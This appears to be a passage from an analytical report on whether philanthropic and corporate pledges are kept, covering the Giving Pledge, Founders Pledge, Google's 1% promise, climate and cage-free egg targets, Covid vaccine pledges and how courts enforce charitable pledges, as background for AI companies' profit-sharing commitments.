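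Musk did not publicly commit the money to the agency. That year he gave $5.7 billion of Tesla stock to his own foundation, and Collins and colleagues estimate the tax benefits at about $4.6 billion. He could argue that the agency never met his condition, since feeding people for a year doesn't solve world hunger, but the agency had never said it would. Musk had chosen a condition that nobody could clearly meet, and he was the only judge of whether anyone had.

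In October 2026 Musk made another promise, to give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" the following year. The current plan covers children with an active Trump Account, a government-backed investment account, and the shares are due in June 2027 (John 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). It is too early to say whether he will give the shares, but the plan covers fewer children than he promised unless every child has an account by then.

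Jeff Bezos declined to sign the Giving Pledge, but in 2020 he publicly pledged $10 billion to fight climate change, all of it to be paid out through his Bezos Earth Fund by 2030. Because he named an amount and a date, anyone can check whether he is on schedule, which no one could judge with confidence for a Giving Pledge signer who intends to give by will. By the autumn of 2026 the fund had granted about $2.4 billion, or roughly $400 million a year. To finish on time it would have to grant about $1.9 billion a year, nearly five times as much. Bezos is behind, but he can afford the full amount and the fund's grants are growing, so he may still pay in full but late.

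George Soros, the investor, never signed either, yet Forbes estimates that he has given away 76 percent of his fortune. He has committed more than $32 billion to philanthropy since 1984, mostly through his Open Society Foundations. Lake cites Forbes's 2024 estimate that $21 billion of that money had been distributed.

But comparing signers with a few famous people can't show whether the Pledge works. Signers look less generous than Soros and more generous than Bezos, neither of whom signed. By Forbes's 2025 count, Bezos had given about 1.7 percent of his fortune over his lifetime, about a tenth of the average for the 32 signers in the study. A broader comparison favors the signers, who make up about 13 percent of US billionaires but, according to the Giving Pledge, seven of the ten most generous American philanthropists of 2026. That is good evidence that the biggest givers tend to sign,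 but weak evidence that signing makes people give, since some of them, like Buffett, were giving long before they signed. The ranking may also favor the very richest donors.

A better test would compare the people who signed with those the founders invited but who declined, and measure how each group's giving changed afterward. Even then, those who signed might have been planning to give more anyway.

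Comparing signers with non-signers would not show whether the pledge changed what other rich people think is normal. If the norm were spreading, though, one would expect a growing share of billionaires to sign. The 57 American signers of 2010 equaled about 14 percent of the country's billionaires. By 2025 the number of American billionaires had more than doubled, and just under 13 percent of them had signed.

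## Promises made before the money exists: founders' equity pledges and experiments

Most people who sign the Giving Pledge are already rich, but the founder of a young company may promise part of a fortune when she has only a modest salary and shares she can't yet sell. Charities approach such founders, and O'Keefe wants AI companies to commit early, because people agree more readily to give up money they don't yet have. The danger is that they will feel differently once they have it.

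### How Founders Pledge works

Founders Pledge, a charity launched in 2015, asks entrepreneurs to promise to give away part of what they make from their companies. Its co-founder David Goldberg told the podcast host Anastasia Koroleva that people discount the future steeply, so promising 5 or 10 percent of a company that has not yet paid out feels like giving away a percentage of nothing. The first founder he approached, Nick Hungerford of the investment company Nutmeg, said he would probably sign because he would owe money only if he made some.

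Altman (2016), in *YC and Founders Pledge*, told the founders backed by his investment firm, Y Combinator, that joining the pledge took about five minutes and cost nothing. According to Founders Pledge's *FAQ*, a founder must promise at least 5 percent of her future proceeds, and the average is over 10 percent. She can set a higher rate for larger sums, such as 10 percent up to some amount and 50 percent above it. Her board and investors don't have to agree, because she is promising her own money, not the company's. Goldberg calls the document a one-page, legally binding contract, though a court might not enforce it.

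Then she usually waits for years. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had given Founders Pledge a grant, published notes of a call with Goldberg as *A conversation with David Goldberg, September 22, 2017* (2017). They put the average time from a startup's first large round of venture capital to its "exit", meaning a sale or stock market listing, at roughly seven years. If the company fails, the pledge is void. If a buyer pays the founder entirely in cash, the whole pledge falls due at once. If she sells only some of her shares, or the buyer pays her over several years, it falls due in parts.

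After the exit, Founders Pledge calls the founder to ask what she cares about, and six to eight weeks later it recommends charities. She doesn't have to follow the advice, and can give to any nonprofit, including one she set up herself, or pay the money into Founders Pledge's donor-advised fund and choose the charities later.

Some members sign when they already expect a payout. Alex Depledge, an entrepreneur quoted on the Founders Pledge website, was negotiating the sale of her company when she signed, and says this made the decision "very real". Her promise is better evidence of generosity than one from a founder whose company will probably fail, because she knew roughly how much it would cost her.

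### What the totals leave out

According to Founders Pledge, by October 2026 more than 2,300 members had pledged $13.6 billion and moved $2 billion to the charitable sector. The amount moved is 15 percent of the amount pledged, but that is not the share of promises kept, because the $13.6 billion is an estimate of what members would owe if all their companies paid out.

According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Founders Pledge made that estimate in 2017 by multiplying the company's valuation by the founder's shareholding and by the percentage she had promised. Suppose investors value a company at $50 million, and a founder who owns 20 percent promises a tenth of her proceeds. Her pledge counts as $1 million. If the company later sells for $200 million and she still owns 15 percent, she owes $3 million. If it fails, she owes nothing. She may also owe very little after a disappointing sale, since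 venture investors usually have the right to get their money back before the founders receive anything.

To judge whether founders keep their promises, one needs to know how much has fallen due. The 2017 notes include a figure for this:

| Stage reached by September 2017 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Pledged, in 1,021 pledges | about $338 million |
| Expected from the 29 exits so far | $18.24 million |
| On its way to charity | $10.18 million |
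| Part of that already with the final recipients | about $3.3 million |

Only about 5 percent of the pledged money had reached the stage where anyone could expect payment. Of that, 56 percent was in the process of being transferred to charity and 18 percent had been received. Some founders were still waiting for their buyers to pay them, so the other $8 million or so was not necessarily in default. A fair test would have followed the same 29 founders for another five years.

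The recent headline totals show how much members have pledged and donated, but not how much their exits have obliged them to give. In April 2025, Founders Pledge's *Our story* reported $11.5 billion pledged and over $1.5 billion donated. Over the next 18 months, pledges grew by about $2.1 billion and donations by about $0.5 billion. Donating $0.5 billion would be an excellent record if members' exits had obliged them to pay that much in that time, but a poor one if they had owed $2 billion. The amount owed also depends on the market. Founders Pledge (2024) reported that many members still had little cash in 2024, when they and their partners moved $238 million to charity and new members pledged $549 million.

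Money "moved to the charitable sector" has not always reached a working charity. Founders Pledge counts all $359 million that members contributed in 2025 as moved, but it handled $297 million in grants that year. The difference presumably stayed in donor-advised accounts. The total may also include ordinary giving that nobody had pledged, and it might omit gifts that members don't report, such as a donation to a local hospital.

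Goldberg has himself criticized idle accounts, telling Koroleva that many donor-advised funds charge a percentage of the money they hold and so have no reason to pass it on to charities quickly. He said Founders Pledge's own fund charged nothing, to avoid that incentive. The charity has since changed its terms. American and British members now choose between a plan with a monthly fee and a free plan under which Founders Pledge keeps any gains on the balance to pay its running costs. It therefore earns a little from undistributed money, though according to the 2025 figures, money going out matched most of what came in.

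More than 560 employees, former employees and investors of companies such as Airbnb, Wise, UiPath and Remitly pledged over $200 million around those companies' listings, according to Founders Pledge. These members' record would be especially useful because all four companies had listed by the end of 2021, so people who promised a share of their proceeds have had years to sell and pay. Some will have owed less than they expected. UiPath's shares had lost more than three quarters of their listing price by the end of 2022, so anyone who still held them had much less to share.

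Goldberg thinks many members would have given to charity without the pledge, but that pledging leads them to commit more and choose better charities. In an essay for Fortune (2026), he and the chief executive of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, called follow-through on the Giving Pledge underwhelming. They put much of the blame on how cumbersome it is to give away large sums. That is plausible, although Goldberg's own organization exists to make the process easier.

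### Companies that promise 1 percent

A company can make a similar promise on its own behalf. Salesforce, Atlassian and other partners launched Pledge 1% in 2014 to spread a practice Salesforce had followed since its founding in 1999. A company that joins promises 1 percent of its equity, staff time, product or profit, or some combination of these. The options differ greatly in cost. One percent of a working year is about 20 hours per employee, and a software company can give away 1 percent of its licenses at almost no cost.

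No outside body audits whether companies follow through. Pledge 1% relies on companies to keep their own promises, whereas Founders Pledge at least keeps in touch with its members and calls them when they sell. A pledge of equity can be much stronger than the other kinds, but only if the company issues the shares to a charity before it lists, because by then it has already fulfilled the pledge.

Google made the best-known promise of this kind shortly before it went public in August 2004. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin told investors that they planned a foundation, which would receive employee time and "approximately 1% of Google's equity and profits in some form" (quoted in Search Engine Watch, *No More Google Foundation Funding For "Foreseeable Future," Says Google*, 2006). They hoped the foundation might one day have more impact on the world than Google itself.

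Google began to pay, but it also widened what the money was for. In October 2005 Google (2005) announced Google.org, which would include the foundation, some of Google's own projects, and partnerships with and contributions to for-profit companies. The Associated Press reported an initial commitment of nearly $1 billion. NextBillion (2005) calculated that $900 million over 20 years would be only $45 million a year, and noted that giving 1 percent of profits was about average for an American company. By early 2006 Google was saying that the 1 percent would fund all of Google.org, not just the foundation.

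This partly redirected the promise, since money intended for a charity could now support businesses. Google was open about the change, and the phrase "in some form" had given it wide latitude. When Larry Brilliant stepped aside as head of Google.org in 2009, he wrote that the company was still committed to the 1 percent, Helft reported.

Whether Google has paid the promised 1 percent of profit depends on which contributions count. Google lists $1 billion in grants and 1 million volunteer hours among its contributions, the same figures its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised in 2017 for the following five years. Its parent company, Alphabet, made about $241 billion in profit from 2018 to 2022, and 1 percent of that is $2.4 billion. If the grants were all the cash it gave in those years, they covered less than half of that amount. Google also gives nonprofits large amounts of free advertising,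 which could easily make up the difference on paper at very little cost to the company.

The equity half of the promise is even more ambiguous. If a charity had received 1 percent of Google's shares at its listing and kept them, they would have been worth more than $25 billion by the time Alphabet's market value passed $3 trillion in 2025. The commitment Google announced in 2005 was worth about $900 million. A promise of "1 percent of equity" can reasonably mean either kind of commitment, so anyone drafting one should state who holds the shares while their value grows.

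### When the wealth disappears

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was getting rich to give nearly all his money away. Forbes put his fortune at about $26 billion at its peak, most of it in FTX and in digital tokens tied to the exchange. He signed the Giving Pledge in June 2022. His FTX Future Fund, launched that February, had committed about $160 million in grants by September.

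In November 2022, FTX filed for bankruptcy. The Future Fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023 for taking customers' money, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Sam Bankman-Fried had promised half his wealth under the Giving Pledge, so on a literal reading he owed nothing under it once FTX's collapse wiped that wealth out. He had also promised grants of fixed amounts to named recipients, some of whom had hired people and made plans, and those promises were broken in the ordinary sense. The bankruptcy estate sought to recover gifts already paid so that it could repay FTX's creditors, and the charity Effective Ventures agreed to return the roughly $27 million it had received in 2022.

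Fraud made this case extreme, but anyone promised shares is exposed to the share price. Canelakes makes the same point about Anthropic's offer to match its employees' gifts. A charity that expects money from one company's founders and staff would be unwise to spend it before it arrives, however sincere the donors are.

### Asking before the win

Founders' records don't show what they would have promised if asked after the sale, but experiments can test how the timing of a request affects giving. Kellner, Reinstein and Riener (2018), in *Ex-ante Commitments to “Give if you Win” Exceed Donations After a Win?*, ran five experiments with 1,363 participants, combining laboratory and field methods. Participants had a chance of winning a small lottery prize. The researchers asked some of them before the draw to commit to a donation if they won, and asked others once the result was known.

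People asked before winning were 23 percent more likely to commit to a donation than winners asked afterward, and they committed 25 percent more. For example, if 40 of every 100 winners would give when asked afterward, about 49 would commit if asked beforehand.

The standard economic model predicts no difference, because the gift comes out of the same prize either way. One explanation for the gap is loss aversion. People dislike losing what they already have, and before the draw they don't have the prize. Another is that people give partly to show others, or themselves, that they are generous. A promise they may never have to pay is weak proof of generosity, so they have to promise more. Someone with a 1 in 10 chance of winning must promise $10 to give as much, on average, as someone who gives $1 outright. A third theory predicts the opposite, because winners may feel happy and give more.

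Kellner, Reinstein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in an earlier version of the research, *Giving and Probability* (2015). They found that men gave more when it was uncertain whether the donation would be collected, even if they already knew their income. This fits the desire to look generous better than it fits loss aversion. That desire would also help explain why a founder with poor odds might promise a very large percentage. But the pattern appeared only in men, so it is weak support for a general theory.

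These experiments compared how much people committed, not how often they failed to pay. If asking early raises the amount promised by 25 percent, a charity must collect more than 80 percent of what people promise (1 ÷ 1.25) to do better than if it had waited and asked the winners.

### Promising now and paying later

Delay alone makes people more willing to promise. In *Time-Inconsistent Charitable Giving*, Andreoni and Serra-Garcia (2016) followed more than 690 students who could give $5 to GiveDirectly over two weeks. In a later version of the paper, they report that about 30 percent of people agreed to give $5 to charity that day, while about 45 percent agreed when payment was a week away.

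Andreoni and Serra-Garcia argue that much of the pleasure of giving comes from deciding to give. People feel that pleasure as soon as they say yes, but feel the loss of the money only when they pay. Delaying payment can therefore change a donor's decision. In a made-up example, giving money to a charity takes away 5 units of a donor's happiness. She gains 3 units from knowing the charity has the money and 1.5 from saying yes. If she has to pay at once, she gains 4.5 units and loses 5, so she refuses.

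Now suppose payment is far enough away that she gives its benefits and costs only 70 percent of their full weight. Saying yes still brings her the full 1.5 today, while the payment counts as a loss of only 1.4 (0.7 × 2), so she agrees. When the bill arrives, she has already enjoyed saying yes, and paying would bring her 3 and cost her 5. She will back out unless refusing would embarrass her by more than 2 units. A founder has even more reason to say yes at the start, because she may never have to pay.

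Some people may promise to give without intending to pay, because saying "later" spares them the discomfort of refusing in person. Andreoni and Serra-Garcia found that many people wanted this flexibility, but a substantial minority had the opposite problem of being tempted to give on the spot.

The same economists also found that non-binding pledges can be useful. In an experiment reported in *The Pledging Puzzle* (Andreoni and Serra-Garcia, 2020), the option to pledge sorted donors into different types, which the charity could then treat differently. Thanking donors who chose to pledge made them less likely to back out. This supports the Giving Pledge's practice of keeping its members in touch with one another, though thanking someone for pledging a small gift is very different from hosting a dinner for billionaires.

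The most discouraging figure comes from real fundraising, where at least 60 percent of people who promised to donate later never did, according to the University of Copenhagen (2022). In November 2016, volunteers for a large Danish charity went door to door in three areas of Copenhagen, and some residents said they would rather donate later by phone. Fosgaard and Soetevent (2022), in *I will donate later!*, studied whether those residents kept their promises.

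The researchers had randomly assigned these residents to six groups. Some promised to give, some had to name an amount, and some had the amount written down and signed by the volunteer, each with or without a deadline. Fosgaard and Soetevent report that people who named an amount kept their promises more often, and that the more formal the promise, the closer the payment came to the promised sum. But many people refused to name an amount, and they gave significantly less. Part of the better record may therefore reflect who was willing to name an amount rather than the effect of naming one.

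In a field experiment published in 2021, the economists Christian Meyer and Egon Tripodi found that people also often went back on pledges to give blood, which takes time and causes some discomfort but requires no money.

### From a few dollars to a fortune

The Copenhagen results don't show that 60 percent of founders will default. Some of the residents probably forgot because the donation was small. A founder is unlikely to forget that she has sold her company, and if she belongs to Founders Pledge, someone will call to remind her of the pledge. Her accountants may also urge her to give in the year of the sale, when a tax deduction is worth most.

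Other differences make founders less likely to pay. A founder who breaks a $50 million promise saves far more than someone who breaks a $5 promise, so she has a stronger reason to put up with feeling guilty or embarrassed. She has also had about seven years to marry, have children or change her mind about charity, while the experiments lasted days or weeks.

People's willingness to give may also depend on how they got the money. A lottery winner knows she was lucky, but a founder may feel she earned every dollar through years of work. Goldberg, unusually, felt he had been lucky when he sold his first company, and he told Koroleva that this was why he wanted to give some of the money back. A founder who credits her own talent might be less willing to give, even if she could easily afford to.

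The experiments are therefore good evidence that people promise more when asked early, but they don't reliably measure how many large promises people keep. The first finding is encouraging for O'Keefe's argument that AI companies should commit early, but it helps only if the promise still holds when the money comes in. A founder can make sure of that by giving away some of her shares before the sale. Founders Pledge's donor-advised fund accepts private shares, and in the US giving them before an exit can also bring a larger tax benefit. Once the founder has given the shares she can't take them back, though the charity then bears the risk that the company fails.

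## Whether companies keep promises tied to a date or an event

Outsiders can't tell how often founders pay their pledges, because they rarely know which pledges have fallen due. A promise with a date avoids that problem. Companies have made thousands of dated promises, mostly about running their business rather than giving money away, and many of the dates have passed.

### Climate targets for 2020

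*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. It uses the targets and results that companies report to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data, and includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of either the company's direct emissions or the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

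Of the 1,041 companies, 633 (61 percent) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8 percent) reported missing them. The other 320 (31 percent) stopped mentioning their targets and never reported a result. Only two energy companies reported missing a target, but about 39 percent of energy companies stopped mentioning theirs, a larger share than in any other industry.

Not all of the silent companies had failed; some had replaced the 2020 target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Finnair, the Finnish national airline, left its 2020 target out of its financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). A tougher target may be better for the climate, but a company that adopts one has still changed its original promise.

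Jiang and her colleagues used emissions data to work out the results for some of the companies that didn't report one, and 63 percent of those appear to have missed their targets. If the same share of all 320 nonreporting companies missed, about 118 met their targets, which would raise the overall rate to 72 percent. Counting only the companies that reported a result gives a rate of 88 percent.

Even 72 percent may overstate how reliably companies keep such promises. The companies reported their own results, and those with 2020 targets had better environmental records than other companies that report to CDP. The pandemic also cut many companies' emissions in 2020, when the targets fell due.

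Missing a target had almost no consequences. The press covered three of the 88 failures, and all three companies had already admitted the failure in their own reports. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed, and only 26 acknowledged it. They found no press coverage of the targets that disappeared. They also found that failure had no significant effect on share prices, environmental ratings or the number of shareholder proposals. But the companies' environmental ratings and press coverage had improved when they first announced the targets.

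The exceptions were FedEx and Kraft Heinz, which made headlines for missing their targets. Around that time, their shares did about 4 and 6 percent worse than expected, respectively, and each company received an environmental proposal from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to show that the headlines caused any of this. But if they did, investors punished the companies that admitted missing their targets and not the ones that stopped mentioning them.

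This is a problem for relying on reputation to enforce promises. A broken promise doesn't hurt a company's reputation if nobody notices it, and a company that expects to fail can usually avoid notice by saying nothing.

### Cage-free eggs

Food companies have a much better record on promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 animal protection groups, tracks these promises every year. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) reports that by July 2025 companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the promises due by the end of 2024. The count covered 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

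The Open Wing Alliance counts companies that don't report as not having fulfilled their promise. In its 2023 report, the Alliance found that 89 percent of companies had fulfilled their promise, 4 percent had not but were reporting progress, and 7 percent were not reporting (Open Wing Alliance, 2023). The climate figure is 61 percent when counted the same way, so it is fair to compare 61 percent with 92 percent.

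The 92 percent figure has its own weaknesses. When Betts (2025) announced it on an online forum, one reader pointed out that it counts companies rather than hens. A small café chain counts as much as a supermarket, so the figure overstates progress if the biggest buyers are the ones falling behind. It also includes companies that finished late, because the Alliance gathered data until July instead of April. Betts replied that the delay was due to workload and that the rate would have risen anyway.

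After a company signs a pledge, campaigners press it to publish its progress each year, and 25 global companies did so for the first time in 2024. The Humane League, a US animal charity, also ranks companies by name. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) lists Hershey and Campbell's in the "Hall of Fame" of the charity's latest ranking of food manufacturers. Land O'Lakes and the baker Flowers Foods are in the "Hall of Shame" because they removed their policies, stopped reporting and missed their 2025 deadlines. The Humane League's *TELL CORPORATE EXECS* lets members of the public write directly to executives at six companies that the charity accuses of abandoning their pledges.

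Some of the campaigners' work makes the promise easier to keep. Several groups help egg producers in Asia build up a supply of cage-free eggs. Compass Group, the world's largest food service company, has agreed to use "impact incentives", payments that support cage-free farms in countries where it can't easily buy the eggs.

It is hard to say how much of the compliance the campaigners caused. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* suggests legislation as another explanation. Ten US states have banned or restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, so companies selling there may have to change their practices regardless of what they promised. The European Union banned the barest cages in 2012 but still allows larger "enriched" ones, so its law can't explain why companies there went fully cage-free.

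The 92 percent also leaves out the promises that fell due in 2025, which include some of the hardest to keep. The American grocery chain Kroger missed its deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Fewer than half of American hens were cage-free in 2025, so not every buyer could have switched by then.

Companies' record is worse in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, names ten multinationals that promised to buy only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025. By November 2026 none had confirmed doing so in Asia. The hotel group IHG reported that 99 percent of its US hotels complied, but none in Greater China. Unilever had reached 100 percent cage-free eggs in Europe and North America but only 7 percent in Asia and Oceania at the last count, in 2023.

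Few of the ten companies openly refused to keep their pledges. The caterer Sodexo moved its deadline to as late as 2035 for countries with little cage-free supply. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Inspire Brands, which owns Dunkin', no longer states its global goal on its website. Unilever said outright that it would end its global commitment. The campaigners chose these ten companies because they had fallen short, so this group doesn't show how companies in general have done. Hilton, for example, reported that its managed hotels in the Philippines were fully cage-free and those in Thailand more than 95 percent.

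Promises about chickens raised for meat have gone much worse. These usually require slower-growing breeds and more space. The German *Masthuhn-Report 2026* (Lebensmittel Fortschritt, 2026) found that 45 of the 64 food companies it examined had promised to meet such standards, many of them by 2026. *Masthühner* (Gschweng, 2026) reports that only three had done so and that most had moved the deadline to 2030.

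### Who decides when a pandemic is over

Two vaccine makers tied their promises to the end of the Covid-19 pandemic, which is more open to interpretation than a calendar date. AstraZeneca promised to sell its vaccine, developed at Oxford University, at no profit "during the pandemic". Its agreement with the Brazilian manufacturer Fiocruz defined that period as ending on July 1, 2021, unless AstraZeneca, "acting in good faith", decided that the pandemic was not over (The Hill's *AstraZeneca’s no-profit pledge for vaccine has expiration date*). The medical charity MSF objected that this let the company charge whatever it liked after that date. It also called the pledge an "empty promise" unless outsiders could see the data behind the price.

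AstraZeneca kept selling at cost after the July date passed. In November 2021, it said it would move to "modest profitability" as new orders came in (Fortune, 2021). It still had hundreds of millions of doses to deliver at no profit under existing agreements, and low-income countries could continue to buy at cost.

Oxfam accused AstraZeneca of breaking its promise "at a time when the pandemic still rages", when 98 percent of people in the poorest countries were not fully vaccinated. It also said the company had promised never to profit from the vaccine in middle-income countries, which the new terms did not protect. The World Health Organization named the Omicron variant two weeks after the announcement and did not end the global emergency until May 2023.

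Whether AstraZeneca kept its promise therefore depends on the buyer. Governments that had already ordered got the promised price, but those that ordered later, unless they were poor, got it only for as long as AstraZeneca thought appropriate. Tying the price to the World Health Organization's declaration would have protected those governments for another 18 months.

Moderna promised on October 8, 2020 that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against other vaccine makers. In March 2022 it narrowed the promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries (Wolters Kluwer's *This may hurt a bit…*, 2024), arguing that supply no longer limited access in many other places. Later that year it sued Pfizer and BioNTech but sought damages only for sales after March 8, 2022, as JUVE Patent reports, so it did not enforce its patents against their sales in the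 first 17 months of the pledge.

In the English case, Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge amounted to consent and protected them until May 5, 2023. The High Court judge, Richards (2024), rejected this defense in *Pfizer, Inc and BioNTech SE v Modernatx, Inc*, which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as the first ruling anywhere on the pledge's scope. He found that the pledge was "at most a temporary forbearance", and that even if Moderna had waived its rights, it had validly withdrawn the waiver by March 7, 2022 (The Global Legal Post's *Partial win for Moderna in Covid-19 vaccine patent battle*). On that reasoning, it did not matter whether the pandemic was still going on.

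A small manufacturer that had built a factory because of Moderna's pledge might have had a stronger case than Pfizer and BioNTech. A month before Moderna made the pledge, the two companies were already planning to make as many as 1.3 billion doses and had finished exploratory talks on selling 200 million to the European Commission, according to the judgment published by The National Archives.

AstraZeneca used its power to decide when its promise ended, whereas Moderna changed what it had promised before the promise ended. A more precise definition of "pandemic" would have constrained AstraZeneca, but it would have helped Moderna's rivals only if Moderna had also given up the right to withdraw.

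### The racial-equity pledges of 2020

After a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, large American companies pledged billions of dollars to racial equity. These pledges are closer to the promises of AI companies because they involved money, but they are also the hardest to check.

In 2021 The Washington Post's *Corporate America's $50 billion promise to confront racial justice* counted $49.5 billion in pledges, using data from 44 of the 50 most valuable US companies. Thirty-seven confirmed paying out at least $1.7 billion in total, or about 3 percent of the amount pledged. The other seven refused to say how much they had spent.

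Most of the money was not yet due, since JPMorgan Chase alone had promised $30 billion over five years, so the unpaid 97 percent can't all be counted as a default. The pledges also included loans and investments that the companies could expect to get back, so money counted as paid was not always given away. *Corporate Racial Equality Investments* (2021), an article in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argued that the critics had ignored how long it takes to design a program and put it into practice.

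A count in 2025 would have been a fairer test, but by then many employers had abandoned their pledges or stopped talking about them, according to HR Brew's *Five years after George Floyd’s murder, many companies have backed away* (2025). In Boston, about 20 organizations had pledged a total of $1 billion, but reporters struggled to tell what the money had bought (The Boston Globe's *Post George Floyd, a look at Boston's billion dollar promise*).

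Corporate racial equity pledges are hard to track, partly because a company that gives directly, unlike a foundation, doesn't have to report its grants. *Are corporations making good on their racial equity pledges?* (Koob and Colar, 2021), by researchers at the philanthropy data organization Candid, looked at the ten largest pledges and found that most of the giving was direct. Many companies also announced one large sum for everything from hiring to donations.

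PayPal's pledge was easier to check. The company announced $530 million, specifying $515 million for outside giving and $15 million for its own diversity programs. A named recipient can also confirm a payment even if the donor publishes nothing, and one of PayPal's, the Local Initiatives Support Corporation, then announced that it had received $62.5 million from PayPal and the software company HubSpot.

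### What made the difference

| Promise | Likely cost | When due | Who checked | Who was promised | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cuts | Varied, highest in heavy industry | 2020 | Almost nobody | The public | 61% met, 31% unreported |
| Cage-free eggs | Low where supply exists | 2024 or earlier | Campaigners, every year | The public | 92% met |
| Better lives for meat chickens | Higher | Often 2026 | Campaigners | The public | 3 of 45 met |
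| AstraZeneca's no-profit vaccine | Forgone profit | Until AstraZeneca judged the pandemic over | Charities, without cost data | Governments, by contract once they ordered | Existing orders at cost, later ones mostly not |
| Moderna's patents | Forgone damages | Until the pandemic ended | Rivals with lawyers | Any vaccine maker | Narrowed after 17 months |
| Racial-equity money | Large, but partly loans | Often over several years | Journalists | Mostly unnamed | 3% confirmed in the first count |

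The six promises differ in too many ways to show what each feature contributes. Comparisons within a single case are more useful because fewer other things vary.

Cost seems to matter a great deal. Companies kept most of their egg promises but very few of their chicken promises, although campaigners tracked both. IHG made the same promise for all its hotels worldwide, and by its own figures almost all of its American hotels complied but none of those in Greater China did. Supply, law and public pressure also differ between the two countries, so price can't be the whole explanation. Still, both cases fit Mowshowitz's view that companies back out when a promise becomes expensive. He goes too far if he means that they always do, since hundreds of companies reported meeting climate targets that almost nobody was checking.

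The evidence on monitoring is decent but weaker. Jiang and colleagues found that companies with more press coverage of their emissions met their targets more often and were less likely to let them disappear. But large, well-run companies may both attract more coverage and be better at meeting targets. More targets disappeared in countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, possibly because a company under scrutiny would rather delete a target than be seen to miss it. Monitors therefore need to keep their own list of promises, as the Open Wing Alliance does, and count the companies that don't report progress.

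A clear date lets outsiders show that a company broke its promise. When the trigger is vague, as in AstraZeneca's case, they can only argue about whether it did. But a date doesn't make a company keep its promise, since all 320 climate targets that disappeared had one.

AstraZeneca also provides the best evidence that a promise is more likely to be kept when it is made to a particular person or government. The company sold the same vaccine during the same pandemic to every buyer, but only buyers with contracts kept the old price. Moderna had made its pledge to the world in general, so it could change the pledge with a statement. A contract is arguably a different kind of promise from a pledge, and O'Keefe argues for using contracts for that reason.

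### How promises to share profit differ

Most of these promises were about operations, and a company could fairly object that sharing profit is different. A company that makes a promise about eggs needs farmers to build new barns, and the baking company Grupo Bimbo blamed "operational feasibility" for missing its deadline. A profitable company can transfer money or shares in a day. The amount it owes under a profit-sharing promise also falls in a bad year, when a promise about eggs may become more expensive to keep. A company that has promised to share profits above some very high level therefore has few honest excuses for not paying.

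An AI company would have a much stronger motive to break its promise than a food company does. Suppose a food company with $5 billion in sales spends $20 million a year on eggs and has promised to switch to cage-free eggs, which cost 30 percent more. Keeping the promise would cost it $6 million a year, about 0.1 percent of sales, and customers may pay part of that. An AI company that had promised a tenth of a $100 billion profit would owe $10 billion, and customers would not cover any of it.

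The egg promise tends to get cheaper over time as more farms convert and more states ban cages, until eventually the company would have switched anyway. The profit promise, by contrast, gets more expensive the better the company does. No law will require the company's rivals to match it unless someone passes a tax like Sanders's, and the company may feel the same competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause.

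So the 92 percent figure for eggs is probably too optimistic a forecast for large promises to share profit. AstraZeneca's pledge is a closer comparison, because the company was giving up profit on a successful product. It did so for many months and on hundreds of millions of doses, then raised the price for buyers to whom it had no contractual obligation yet.

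## Whether a pledge can be enforced

AstraZeneca kept its old price for governments that already had contracts to buy. A charity waiting for a gift is usually in a weaker position, because the donor gets nothing in return, and under American and English law such a promise is generally not a contract. American courts have still enforced many such pledges, but a charity can't count on that.

### When a promise of a gift binds

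Courts normally enforce a promise only if the person making it asked for something in exchange, which is called consideration. A founder who promises a hospital $1 million because she admires it has asked for nothing. If the hospital agrees to name a ward after her in return, she may have made a bargain.

In June 1921 Mary Yates Johnston of Jamestown, New York, signed a pledge of $5,000 to Allegheny College, due thirty days after her death. She wrote that the gift should carry her name and fund the education of students preparing for the ministry. She paid $1,000 in 1923, but in July 1924 she told the college she was withdrawing the promise. After she died, the college sued her executor for the rest.

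The college won by five votes to two. In *Allegheny College v. National Chautauqua County Bank of Jamestown* (1927), Chief Judge Cardozo reasoned that by accepting the $1,000, the college had implicitly promised to publicize the fund under the donor's name. She wanted to be remembered, so that promise made the pledge a bargain. It didn't matter whether the publicity was worth $5,000, because courts don't ask whether a promisor got a good price. Judge Kellogg, dissenting, saw no reason to "strain ourselves" to turn a gift into a trade. Kellogg's account is closer to how most people would see it. But many large gifts come with naming rights, so Cardozo's reasoning gives charities a useful argument and donors who want to be bound an easy way to arrange it.

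A charity can also invoke promissory estoppel, the rule that enforces a promise without a bargain because someone reasonably acted on it. *The Uncertain Role of Reliance in the Enforcement of Charitable Subscriptions* (Abely, 2022) describes a 1958 case in which a hospital had gone ahead with a $7.5 million building, which was about a fifth finished when the donor died. The court enforced the pledge against the donor's estate. Judges thought it good for society that people keep charitable promises, and Abely finds that they often accepted very slight evidence of reliance, or even invented some.

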